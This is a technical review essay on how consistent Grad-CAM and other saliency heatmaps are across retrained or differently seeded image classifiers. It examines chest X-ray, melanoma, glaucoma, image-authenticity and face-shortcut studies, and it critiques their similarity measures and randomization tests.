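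Arun and colleagues misleadingly describe the two InceptionV3s as "different randomly initialized instances". According to their methods section, the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, and only the final layer was new. InceptionV3 has 2,048 channels at the top, so a new layer with one output has 2,049 of the network's roughly 22 million weights. At most about 0.01% of the weights could have started from different random values. The order of the training X-rays could also have differed.

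Starting from the same ImageNet weights probably made the two networks' maps more alike. An ImageNet network already has detectors for edges, textures and shapes, and Arun and colleagues adjusted them with a low learning rate for no more than 20 passes through the data, so many channels may have kept roughly the same role in both copies. In the experiment by Woerl and colleagues, networks that started from the same random weights still produced quite different heatmaps, but those networks had to learn all their features during training.

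The study therefore measures variation between fine-tuning runs, which is useful because hospitals and researchers often start from pretrained networks. Networks trained from scratch on the same X-rays would probably agree less. The U-Nets had no pretraining, so their agreement did not depend on shared ImageNet features.

### How much can one cell change?

Arun and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have affected its scores. They report that the grid is 10×10 at the last convolutional layer of both architectures, so a single changed activation could alter a large part of the enlarged map.

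If the X-rays are 320 pixels wide, each of the 100 cells covers 32×32 pixels, or 1% of the image. Bilinear interpolation spreads a change in one cell as far as the centres of the neighbouring cells, so it affects a patch of about 64×64 pixels, or 4% of the image. The change is largest in the middle of the patch and fades to zero at the edges. These percentages are the same for any image size.

A difference confined to a 4% patch is too small to explain a low SSIM score. With 7×7 windows, about 5% of the windows would touch the patch, so even if the score in all of them fell from 1 to 0, the average would fall only to 0.95. On the same assumption, more than ten cells would have to change to bring a perfect score below 0.5. This is quite possible after retraining, which changes weights throughout the network, but the low score would then come from a broad difference between the maps.

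One cell can have a much larger effect if it is the brightest and the software rescales each map by its largest value. Suppose the brightest cell doubles and nothing else changes. After rescaling, every other cell has half its former value. In a window where one map is exactly half as bright as the other, the SSIM is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} \times \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64,$$

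leaving aside the small constants. The score would then fall in most windows where the map is not empty, even though 99 of the 100 cells had not changed before rescaling.

A coarse grid can also raise the score by hiding small shifts. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM scored above 0.5 while four methods with much finer maps scored below it, so the coarse grid was evidently not always a handicap.

Arun and colleagues propose this plausible resolution effect in their discussion but do not test it. They could have done so by averaging the finer maps down to 10×10, and the same approach would work for Woerl and colleagues' maps.

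### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

The study also included a test that does the opposite of retraining. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a photograph without a trained network. They wanted to know whether such heatmaps depended on what the network had learned.

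Their main test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the top layer down to the first. After each step, they make a new heatmap and compare it with the original. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a heatmap that still looks the same cannot be explaining the network's decision.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the labels of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A heatmap that looks the same whether the network was trained on shuffled or real labels depends little on the relationship between images and labels.

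Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which removes negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image were harder to judge by eye. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of an Inception network had random weights, because the bird was in the image itself.

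The results depended on how similarity was measured. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps from the randomized Inception network stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed the test. Researchers still use the test and run into this problem. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, the maps from randomized networks were closer to the originals by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

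Randomizing a network's weights should change its heatmap, because the network can no longer do the task. The AUC of Arun and colleagues' networks fell to 0.5 after randomization, the same as guessing. Retraining also changes the network, but it does the task about as well as before, so a doctor would hope for a similar heatmap.

### Repeatable because it ignores the network

Arun and colleagues passed a method on this test if its map from the fully randomized network was less similar to the original than two random maps from the trained network were to each other. The next table gives the SSIM and repeatability of Grad-CAM and XRAI.

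| Maps compared | Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumothorax | Grad-CAM, pneumonia | XRAI, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and randomized network | 0.430 | 0.814 | 0.369 | 0.723 |
| Random pairs, one trained network | 0.435 | 0.631 | 0.542 | 0.646 |
| Two trained networks | below 0.5 | 0.643 | above 0.5 | 0.836 |

Grad-CAM passed on both sets, though only by 0.005 for pneumothorax. The narrow margin doesn't count against it, because a randomized map that is no more like the original than another patient's map has lost whatever was specific to that X-ray. For the same reason, a method that depended entirely on the learned weights could narrowly fail by chance.

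XRAI failed on both sets. For pneumothorax, the randomized network's maps were more similar to the first trained network's (0.814) than the second trained network's maps were (0.643). For pneumonia, the order was reversed, with 0.723 for the randomized network and 0.836 for the second trained one, so the learned weights had some effect there.

The regions are a likely reason. XRAI divides the X-ray into regions before ranking them, and it bases their borders on the image, whichever network is being explained. Two maps of the same X-ray will therefore share many borders even if the networks rank the regions differently. Arun and colleagues attribute XRAI's high repeatability to merging small regions into larger ones, which they think reduces the differences between trained networks. Merging probably does reduce them, but the randomization test suggests that it also hides differences that should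 be visible.

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), an earlier and shorter paper by the same group, found a similar contrast on the pneumonia X-rays. XRAI maps barely changed when the researchers randomized the weights or retrained the network on randomly flipped labels, whereas Grad-CAM maps changed the most of any method. Grad-CAM maps were also the most similar across the two architectures. In the longer study, XRAI maps were the most similar, with an SSIM of 0.754. The shorter paper measured similarity with rank correlation instead of SSIM, which may explain the different result.

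In the extreme case, a method ignores the weights altogether. Write $E(x, \theta)$ for the heatmap of image $x$ from a network with weights $\theta$. An edge detector uses only the image, so $E(x, \theta) = g(x)$ for some fixed function $g$. Two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ then have identical maps:

$$E(x, \theta_1) = g(x) = E(x, \theta_2).$$

A map that doesn't depend on the network is perfectly repeatable but explains nothing about any of the networks. The maps for two networks have an SSIM of 1, and the signal-to-noise ratio over any number of networks is infinite.

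A heatmap that depends on neither the network nor the patient's own X-ray can still do well at locating disease. As a baseline for localization, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation X-rays and used the result as the heatmap for every patient. Retraining the network would not change this map. It scored 0.465 for pneumonia, where only XRAI scored higher among the eight methods, at 0.519. For pneumothorax, it scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM was not significantly different.

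High repeatability is therefore good evidence for a method only if the method also responds to the weights. On these X-rays, Grad-CAM responded to the weights, but its repeatability may have been little better than chance. XRAI was more repeatable, but, at least for pneumothorax, much of the agreement seems to have come from the X-ray itself.

XRAI's failure is not conclusive, because the result of the randomization test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. The researchers trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape, then compared their heatmaps with those of a random network. Input gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, although guided backpropagation had failed the original.

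Chest X-rays all have ribs, lungs and a heart in roughly the same places, so a trained and a random network may highlight some of the same structures because those structures stand out. A similar experiment could use X-rays that show both a pneumothorax and a pacemaker, with some networks trained to detect one and some to detect the other. If XRAI highlighted the same regions for both kinds of network, its repeatability would come from the image.

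## Equally accurate networks with different heatmaps: skin lesions and glaucoma

Two equally accurate networks can produce different heatmaps for the same image. At least one heatmap may misrepresent its network, or both may be right because the networks rely on different parts of the image. Studies of skin lesions and glaucoma found substantial disagreement between heatmaps but did not test which explanation was correct. Other experiments suggest that much of the disagreement comes from differences between the networks, although there is less evidence of this for Grad-CAM than for input gradients.

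### Thirty melanoma classifiers

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in magnified photographs of skin. Each started as an Inception network already trained on ImageNet, and their average AUC was 85%.

They ran Grad-CAM twice on the same network and photograph and got identical maps, with an SSIM of 1. When they randomized the weights of selected layers, starting near the top, the SSIM fell by 23% at the first step and by 2% to 4% at each of four later steps. They also compared maps from three networks that all had an AUC of 85% and reported an average variation in SSIM of 20%.

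They do not explain how they calculated the 20%. It probably means that maps from different networks had an average SSIM of about 0.8, which is 20% below a perfect score. It could also mean that the SSIM differed by 20% from one pair of networks to another, in which case we could not tell from it how similar the maps were.

If the average SSIM was 0.8, it overstates how similar the maps were, because empty areas raise the SSIM. The randomization check is a more useful comparison. If its five losses add up, randomizing all the selected layers lowered the SSIM by 36% in total. Switching to an equally accurate network would then have changed the maps more than half as much as destroying the learned weights in those layers.

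The networks differed in more than their random seeds. Young and colleagues used 15 random subsets of the training photographs and searched for settings such as the learning rate and the number of units in the final layers. Setting aside the test photographs left 5,203 moles, so if each subset contained 818 of them, two subsets would share only about 16% of their moles. The 20% is therefore closer to the variation between research groups using the same collection than to training noise.

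### A map of the dark corners

In one example, two of the networks with an AUC of 85% classified the same melanoma differently, the first as a melanoma with 99.9% confidence and the second as a mole with 99.6% confidence. The second network's maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues conclude that it had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that coincided with a diagnosis in the training photographs but has no medical connection to it.

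They may well be right, but these two networks gave different answers, so they are not an example of reaching the same answer in different ways. If each map explained its own network's answer, one showed evidence for a melanoma and the other for a mole, so the maps should have differed. Two equally accurate networks that each misclassify 15% of the photographs can disagree on up to 30% of them. The 30 networks did make different mistakes, although at least 25 of them got the same 17 photographs wrong.

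All 30 networks mistook one mole for a melanoma, and the Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire mole. Young and colleagues call that map clinically meaningless. A map this coarse can hide disagreement between networks, because one that relied on the mole's border and one that relied on its colour could both highlight the whole mole.

Young and colleagues suggest ignoring a prediction when its heatmap highlights an irrelevant area. This would work only if the heatmap correctly showed which areas the network relied on.

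### Glaucoma and the sectors of the optic disc

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and changes the appearance of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the back of the eye. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, trained networks to detect the disease from photographs of the disc. They divided 591 training photographs into five parts, or folds. For each of four architectures, they trained five networks, leaving out a different fold each time. The 20 networks were 87% to 97% accurate on 148 test photographs.

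Sigut and colleagues compared heatmaps by sector instead of by pixel. Doctors divide the optic disc into six sectors, and the background counted as a seventh. For each map, they kept only the pixels above 75% of the maximum value and calculated what share of them fell in each sector. This gave 1,036 numbers per network, seven for each test photograph. They then computed the rank correlation between the numbers from different networks.

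| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trained and randomized | At most about 0.25, positive or negative |
| Two folds, VGG19 or InceptionV3 | Medians mostly 0 to 0.25, highest values near 0.5 |
| Two folds, ResNet50 or Xception | Higher medians, some values above 0.5 |
| Two architectures, same fold | About 0.125 on average |

For VGG19 and InceptionV3, then, heatmaps from two networks trained on different folds typically agreed no more than heatmaps from a trained network and a random one sometimes did.

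A simple case shows how little agreement this is. Suppose that the brightest pixels of every map all fall in one sector, that each network chooses every sector equally often, and that two networks choose the same sector on a share $a$ of the photographs. The correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{7a - 1}{6}.$$

A correlation of 0.25 means that the networks choose the same sector on 36% of the photographs, and a correlation of 0.5 means that they do so on 57%. By chance, they would agree on 14%.

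The 75% cutoff can make similar maps look different. Suppose one map has a value of 1 in one sector and 0.7 in another, and a second map has these values reversed. Both maps highlight the same two sectors, but the cutoff leaves a different sector in each.

### No separate result for Grad-CAM

Sigut and colleagues started with nine heatmap methods. They dropped guided backpropagation and Score-CAM because some of those maps stayed too similar when they retrained the networks with half the labels changed. They kept Grad-CAM, but their results for different folds combine all seven remaining methods, with no separate value for Grad-CAM.

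The combined results are a poor guide to Grad-CAM. Four of the seven methods are the input gradient or variants of it, and two of these, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, had a median correlation of 0.94 with each other. Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with the other methods, even on the same network, so its agreement between folds could be well above or below the median.

Changing the fold changes the training data as well as the random seed. Any two networks of the same architecture shared about 355 of their 473 training photographs, so about a quarter differed. Randomness in training may also have contributed to the disagreement. Each network had a new layer of 128 units connected to every cell of the top grid. In a ResNet50, that layer would add about 12.8 million new weights, whereas the chest X-ray classifiers had at most 2,049. Training several networks on the same photographs with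 different seeds would show how much of the disagreement came from the data.

### Wrong maps or different evidence

Write $E_n$ for the heatmap of network $n$, $R_n$ for how much each part of the image really matters to that network, and $\varepsilon_n$ for the heatmap's error. Two heatmaps of the same image then differ by

$$E_1 - E_2 = (R_1 - R_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2).$$

Comparing heatmaps measures how much they differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the networks and how much from error in the maps. If most of it is error, the maps are unreliable even for checking a single network. If most of it comes from the networks, each map is still useful for checking its own network, though not as a general guide to melanomas.

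Sigut and colleagues caution against blaming the heatmaps when they differ between networks. A photograph may contain several signs of glaucoma, each sufficient for a diagnosis, and networks that learn different signs can be equally accurate. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) calls this predictive multiplicity and cites earlier work in which similarly accurate models had very different explanations. However, neither the skin-lesion nor the glaucoma study shows that its networks learned different signs.

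Unexpected locations are not proof of error either. In the glaucoma study, the background was the highest-scoring sector for about 17% of the test photographs, averaged over methods and architectures. This may not be another case of dark corners, because Sigut and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that the area around the disc, including its nerve fibres, contains signs of glaucoma.

Even with fixed random seeds, training can produce different networks. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, fixed the seeds and trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs, once on a graphics card and once on an ordinary processor. The two versions were 84.9% and 83.6% accurate, but their weights were completely different. Their Grad-CAM maps of a chow also differed, and one version mistook the dog for a cat. Training again on the same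 hardware reproduced both the weights and the map, so the difference between the maps came from the networks.

Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, also argue that the networks cause the differences between heatmaps. They varied the seed, data order and dropout, then trained a classifier to tell which of two networks a heatmap came from. The less accurate the classifier was, the more consistent they rated the heatmaps. Consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients for DenseNet121 networks, compared with 0.94 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Watson and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

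This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so different runs reach nearly the same solution. The high score shows that explanations stay the same when the model does, but it doesn't test whether they remain accurate when the model changes. The measure is also strict, since two networks' maps could highlight the same areas and still be easy to tell apart by a faint texture.

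### Stability when an image leaves the training set

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested Grad-CAM. They borrowed from algorithmic stability the principle that removing one training example should not change the result much. They trained five networks, each leaving out a different fold of the data. For each image, they compared the heatmap from the network that had not trained on it with the heatmaps from the four that had.

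If both networks classified the image correctly, the maps should be similar. The measure for this is mean generalizability, or MeGe:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar d}, \qquad d = 1 - \lvert \rho \rvert .$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two maps, and $\bar d$ is the average of $d$ over all pairs in which both networks were right. If only one network was right, the maps should differ more. Relative consistency, or ReCo, measures how well $d$ separates these two cases, with 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none.

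They also measured fidelity by blanking out random sets of pixels and calculating how well the heatmap's total over those pixels predicted the drop in the network's score. The table shows the results for ResNet18s trained on CIFAR10.

| Method | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Input gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

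On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, Grad-CAM had a MeGe of 0.67 and a ReCo of 0.59.

The MeGe scores are useful for little beyond ranking the methods. Because $d$ cannot exceed 1, MeGe should never fall below 0.5, but the input gradient scored 0.45, so the scores cannot have come from exactly the published formula. Taking the absolute value of the correlation treats a map and its exact opposite as identical. It also favours coarse maps, because their larger chance correlations no longer cancel out in the average.

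ReCo is more relevant to whether the differences come from the maps or the networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.64, which means its maps tended to differ more when the networks disagreed about the class, so the differences were not just random error. But if each map explained its own network's answer, part of the score could come from comparing maps for different classes, as with the two diagnoses of the melanoma.

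Better evidence comes from networks that Fel and colleagues deliberately damaged, either by adding noise to the weights of up to 30% of the layers or by training with up to 30% of the labels wrong. As the damage increased, the maps from different folds agreed less, but on ImageNet their fidelity hardly changed. Apparently the networks grew less alike, while the maps still described each network about as well as before. This fits the view that much of the disagreement between maps reflected real differences between networks, although ordinary retraining is a much milder change than this damage.

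Changing the type of network also had a large effect on the input gradient's consistency. Fel and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. On CIFAR10, the ReCo of the input gradient rose from 0.15 to 0.81, while Grad-CAM's only rose from 0.64 to 0.67. The new networks also had only three convolutional layers, so the Lipschitz limit may not explain the whole increase. The experiment doesn't settle whether Grad-CAM's consistency depends heavily on the network too.

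### Hiding the area in dispute

A direct test would be to hide the areas where two networks' maps disagree and measure how each network's score changes. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich came close to this with a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten, using an InceptionV3 and an Xception pretrained on ImageNet. For both "toy poodle" and "Persian cat", InceptionV3's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the area around the paws, while Xception's highlighted the animals' heads. They then cut the paws out of the photograph. The table shows each class's rank among the network's predictions before and after.

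| Class | InceptionV3 | Xception |
|---|---|---|
| Toy poodle | 2nd to 4th | 8th to 2nd |
| Persian cat | 16th to 2nd | 11th to 13th |

If the maps were right, removing the paws should have lowered the probabilities of both classes in InceptionV3 and made little difference in Xception. "Toy poodle" did fall in InceptionV3, from 8.0% to 1.8%, and it rose in Xception, so the paws evidently affected the two networks differently. But "Persian cat" rose in InceptionV3 from 0.5% to 3.0%, even though its map had highlighted the missing area, so that map was misleading. Ranks and probabilities are crude measures, however, because a class can rise just because others fall, so logits would be better.

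A full test would hide two areas in turn. Let $A$ be an area that is bright only in the first network's map and $B$ an area of the same size that is bright only in the second's. Both maps should explain the same class. Write $d_n(A)$ for the drop in network $n$'s logit when $A$ is hidden, and calculate

$$I = \big[d_1(A) - d_1(B)\big] - \big[d_2(A) - d_2(B)\big].$$

Suppose hiding $A$ lowers the first network's logit by 3.0 and the second's by 0.5, while hiding $B$ lowers them by 0.4 and 2.6. Then $I = 2.6 + 2.1 = 4.7$, and the maps correctly show that the networks rely on different areas. If hiding $A$ lowers both logits by 2 and hiding $B$ lowers both by 1, then $I = 0$. Both networks rely more on $A$, so the second network's map is wrong. Because logits can have different scales in different networks, we should first divide each drop by the drop from hiding the whole object.

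If a network can recognise glaucoma from either of two sectors, hiding one may barely lower its score, even though it uses both. Hiding both together, or showing each by itself, would reveal this. Covering an area with a grey square might also lower the score just because no training image contained one. Repeating the test with several fillings, and with an area that is dark in both maps, would help rule this out.

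Young and colleagues published their 30 trained networks, so anyone could try this on the melanoma without training new ones. If the second network relied on the dark corners, filling them with the colour of the surrounding skin should sharply lower its score for a mole and affect the first network's mole score much less. If the second network's score hardly changed whatever the corners were filled with, its heatmap would probably be wrong about them.

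## Where Grad-CAM maps stay stable across random seeds

Grad-CAM maps can be almost identical across random seeds if most of the network stays the same. In April 2026, researchers reported an experiment in which only a small part of each network changed between training runs. The networks predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated images. For four of the six architectures, maps from ten runs had an average correlation of 0.99. Other studies retrained whole networks, so the variation they found doesn't contradict this result.

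### Sixty networks that rate images

The researchers wanted to know whether heatmaps could show what people rely on when they judge an image's authenticity. Twenty-five people had rated each image, and the networks had to predict the average rating. All six architectures were pretrained. One of them, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet50 trained on unlabeled images.

The researchers froze the pretrained weights and attached a regression head, a few fully connected layers that turn the network's features into a single number. For each architecture, they trained ten heads, each with new random initial weights and a new random split of the images into training and validation sets. They then ran Grad-CAM on 138 test images at a late convolutional layer, using the predicted rating in place of a logit.

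The table shows how well the maps agreed on average across the 45 possible pairs of an architecture's ten variants. Overlap is the number of pixels in the top 5%, 15% or 25% of both maps, divided by the number in that top share of at least one.

| Architecture | Correlation | Overlap, top 5% | Overlap, top 15% | Overlap, top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
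| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

If two equally large areas share a fraction $s$ of their pixels, their overlap is $s/(2-s)$. An overlap of 0.77 means that the maps share about 87% of their brightest pixels, and 0.41 means about 58%. Randomly chosen pixels would have an overlap of 0.03 at the top 5% and 0.14 at the top 25%, which explains part of the rise from left to right.

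The abstract singles out EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins as especially stable, but EfficientNetB3 came second to last on every measure in the table.

These maps kept their negative values, so the high correlations don't come from areas that a final ReLU had set to zero. But the study has no baseline correlation between maps of different images, so some of the agreement could reflect a general tendency to highlight the middle of the picture.

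### Only the channel weights could change

Write $f_m$ for the features that the frozen network passes to the head, and $h_n$ for the head of variant $n$. By the chain rule, the Grad-CAM weight of channel $k$ is

$$\alpha_{n,k} = \sum_m \frac{\partial h_n}{\partial f_m}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

The bracket depends only on the image and the frozen network, so it is the same for all ten variants. The feature maps $A^k$ are also the same. Leaving aside a later pruning step, the maps of two variants therefore differ by

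$$L_1 - L_2 = \sum_k (\alpha_{1,k} - \alpha_{2,k})\,A^k .$$

After full retraining, the difference would be $\sum_k \alpha_{1,k}A_1^k - \sum_k \alpha_{2,k}A_2^k$, where the two networks also have different feature maps.

In the cat example from the first section, changing the channel weights alters the map much less than moving one channel's peak. The two channels had weights of 1 and −0.5, which gave a map of 4 and 0.5 in the top row and −1.5 and 0 in the bottom row. If a second head changes the weights by 20% and 40%, to 0.8 and −0.7, the map becomes 3.2, 0.1, −2.1 and 0, and its correlation with the original is still 0.99. If the weights stay the same but retraining moves the pointed-ear channel's peak one cell to the right, swapping its values of 4 and 1, the correlation drops to 0.39.

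Two heads using the same frozen features could still give the channels opposite weights, which would make the bright areas of one map dark in the other. The high correlations suggest that the heads learned to use the features in similar ways, as the researchers conclude. The researchers also note that the result describes the stability of the head, not of the architecture.

It is less clear how closely the maps reflect what each head learned. Measured by overlap, the two VGGs had the most repeatable maps or close to it, but their predicted ratings agreed least between runs, with a correlation of 0.84. For DenseNet161, the predictions correlated at 0.90 and the maps at only 0.78. One check would be to train some heads on shuffled ratings. If their maps also agreed closely with the originals, most of the agreement between runs would come from the frozen feature maps. The researchers did not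 run such a test.

Other experiments trained more of the network. The chest X-ray classifiers started from shared ImageNet weights and then adjusted them, and the thirty networks in the study by Woerl and colleagues learned all their features from scratch. A correlation of 0.99 between heads on one frozen network is therefore not evidence of how well maps would agree in either setting.

### What pruning does to the comparison

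Before making the maps, the researchers pruned each variant. They removed a channel from the target layer, measured the prediction error, and repeated this for every channel. They then deleted the channel whose removal lowered the error most, and continued until no deletion helped. With a mask $m_{n,k}$ that is 1 for the channels that variant $n$ keeps and 0 for the rest, the map becomes

$$L_n = \sum_k m_{n,k}\,\alpha_{n,k}\,A^k .$$

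Pruning could make the maps more alike. It removes channels that add noise to the map without improving the prediction. It may also have kept similar channels in all ten variants, because each was pruned using ratings of the same 138 images that the maps explain. For Barlow Twins, pruning raised the correlation between predicted and human ratings on those images from 0.62 to 0.80, but the researchers rightly warn against treating such gains as evidence of better performance on new images.

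Pruning could also make the maps differ, because each variant loses its own set of channels. DenseNet161 lost 41% of its channels on average. If pruning removed channels independently in each variant, two variants would share only about 35% of the original channels. ResNet152 lost 8%, so two of its variants would share 84%.

The amount of pruning does not explain which architectures were stable. Barlow Twins lost 28% of its channels and reached a correlation of 0.99, while EfficientNetB3 lost 8% and reached 0.85. The study reports no consistency values for unpruned variants, so pruning could have raised or lowered consistency overall.

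DenseNet161's low score may be due more to the choice of layer. The target was the last convolution in the final block, which in a standard DenseNet161 produces only 48 of the 2,208 features that reach the head. After pruning, about 28 channels would remain. A change in one weight can then visibly alter the whole map, whereas many such changes would average out in a map built from 2,048 channels.

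LIME's results fit this explanation, since LIME does not use the feature maps. Its maps had a correlation of 0.85 across the DenseNet161 variants, almost the same as the 0.86 for ResNet152. EfficientNetB3 was lowest at 0.76, so the variants themselves may have differed more. LIME is a rough check, though, because it hid the same image segments for every variant, which makes the maps more likely to agree, and its simple model captured only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

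### Different architectures, different maps

Agreement between architectures was much weaker. For each image, the researchers averaged the ten maps from each architecture and compared these averages between architectures. Grad-CAM correlations were low to moderate on average, although some images had strong agreement. LIME correlations were mostly low. A third method, which covers small squares of the image and measures the change in the predicted rating, gave correlations near zero except between the two VGGs, where the correlation was 0.35.

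The frozen-feature explanation would predict this, since each architecture has its own feature maps. But architectures also differ in their layers and grid sizes, and Barlow Twins was pretrained differently, so the comparison overstates the effect of a new random seed. A more informative test would be to pretrain several ResNet50s from different seeds, freeze each one, and train a head on it.

The VGGs also show that maps can be very stable even when a network tracks something other than what it was trained to predict. Ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict one by tracking the other. After the researchers controlled for quality, the VGGs' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other architectures. Someone who saw only ten nearly identical VGG16 maps might mistake them for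 strong evidence about what makes an image look authentic.

The correlation between map consistency and prediction error was weak and not significant for any architecture, so a stable map did not indicate that a network had rated the image accurately. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, maps were somewhat more consistent on images that people found more authentic, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.25 respectively.

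### Stable ranks over a thousand faces

A summary of many maps may be stable across seeds even if individual maps vary. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect networks that rely on spurious correlations, or shortcuts. Its method, OSCAR, compares three networks. In one experiment on face photographs, the first network learned to detect blond hair from 10,000 images in which all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. The second learned the same task from a more balanced set, and the third learned to predict gender.

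OSCAR turns the Grad-CAM maps from each network into a single ranking of image regions. It divides every map into blocks, averages the values in each block, and ranks the blocks from most to least important. It then takes each block's median rank over the 1,000 test photographs:

$$R^M_r = \operatorname{median}_i\big(\mathrm{rank}^M_{i,r}\big),$$

where $M$ is the network, $r$ the block and $i$ the photograph. If the first network uses gender as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the gender network's. The two could also agree simply because every network favours the middle of the face, so Achara and colleagues remove whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain. Write T for the network under test, S for the gender network and B for the balanced one. The partial correlation is

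$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}} .$$

If T and S have a correlation of 0.9, their partial correlation controlling for B is 0.87 when each has a correlation of 0.5 with B, but 0.47 when each has a correlation of 0.9 with B.

In the main experiment with a 16×16 partition, the partial correlation was 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3. Achara and colleagues also trained each model with 100 different seeds. They plot the results without listing values, and describe both the ordinary and the partial correlations as highly stable for these two architectures. A variant that removes B's influence only from T was slightly less stable. For VGG16, the partial correlation was more stable with relevance propagation than with Grad-CAM, while for MobileNetV3 it was more stable with Grad-CAM.

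Achara and colleagues credit some of this stability to the blocks, which smooth out noise in individual pixels. That is unlikely to matter much for Grad-CAM, because the blocks mostly divide up values that interpolation has already smoothed. On a 224-pixel image, each block is 14 or 16 pixels wide, while one cell of a ResNet50's top-layer map is 32 pixels wide. The exact block width is unclear because they describe 16×16 as the block size, which would give 196 blocks, but also mention 256 regions, which suggests a grid of 16 by 16 blocks.

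Taking the median over 1,000 photographs probably stabilizes the ranking far more. If the random errors in a block's rank are independent across photographs and follow a bell curve, the median's error is about 25 times smaller than a single photograph's. The median does not remove a change that affects every photograph, so if one training run produces a network that relies on the chin and another produces one that relies on the eyes, their median rankings will still differ.

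OSCAR's correlation could stay the same even then, because it compares networks within a set and not across seeds. With one seed, the hair and gender networks might both rank the chin first, and with another, both might rank the eyes first, with a partial correlation of 0.96 each time. This is plausible for the skewed training set, where gender predicted hair colour correctly in 99.5% of the images. The two networks had almost the same task and, like all the others, started from ImageNet weights, so they were likely to learn similar features, whatever those features were.

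The measure does respond to a real change in the data, since the partial correlation on faces went from strongly positive to negative when Achara and colleagues raised the number of exceptions to the hair-gender pattern from 25 to 2,000 in each group. OSCAR can therefore consistently detect whether a network uses a shortcut, even if the heatmap of a particular face would change with the seed. It needs images that line up, as cropped faces roughly do, because otherwise the same block would cover different features.

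### Approaching the final map within one run

Grad-CAM maps also become more like their final form as a single network trains. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, saved copies of their networks at intervals throughout training and used SSIM to compare each copy's heatmaps with those of the finished network. For Grad-CAM and LIME, similarity to the final map rose with accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the maps reflect what the network is learning, which agrees with Grad-CAM's results in the randomization tests.

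But it tells us nothing about whether a second run would reach the same map. Write $M^a_e$ for the map after epoch $e$ of run $a$. At the last epoch, the comparison is between a map and itself, so

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(M^a_{\text{final}}, M^a_{\text{final}}) = 1 .$$

The same is true of run $b$. The two networks' final maps might highlight different parts of the object, and both curves would still end at 1. Repeatability depends on $\mathrm{SSIM}(M^a_{\text{final}}, M^b_{\text{final}})$, which this experiment did not measure. Even within a run, the maps may become more similar because the weights tend to approach their final values during training, not because accuracy improves.

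The COSE score combines consistency and sensitivity. A method is consistent if its map stays the same when a change to the image leaves the prediction unchanged, and sensitive if its map changes when the prediction does, whether because of a change to the image or further training. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score of seven methods, at 64.7%, but on a collection of bird species with a ResNet50 it scored only 44.0%, compared with 60.1% for integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights such broad areas that differences between models are hard to see. The same could be true of some of the very stable maps in the authenticity study.

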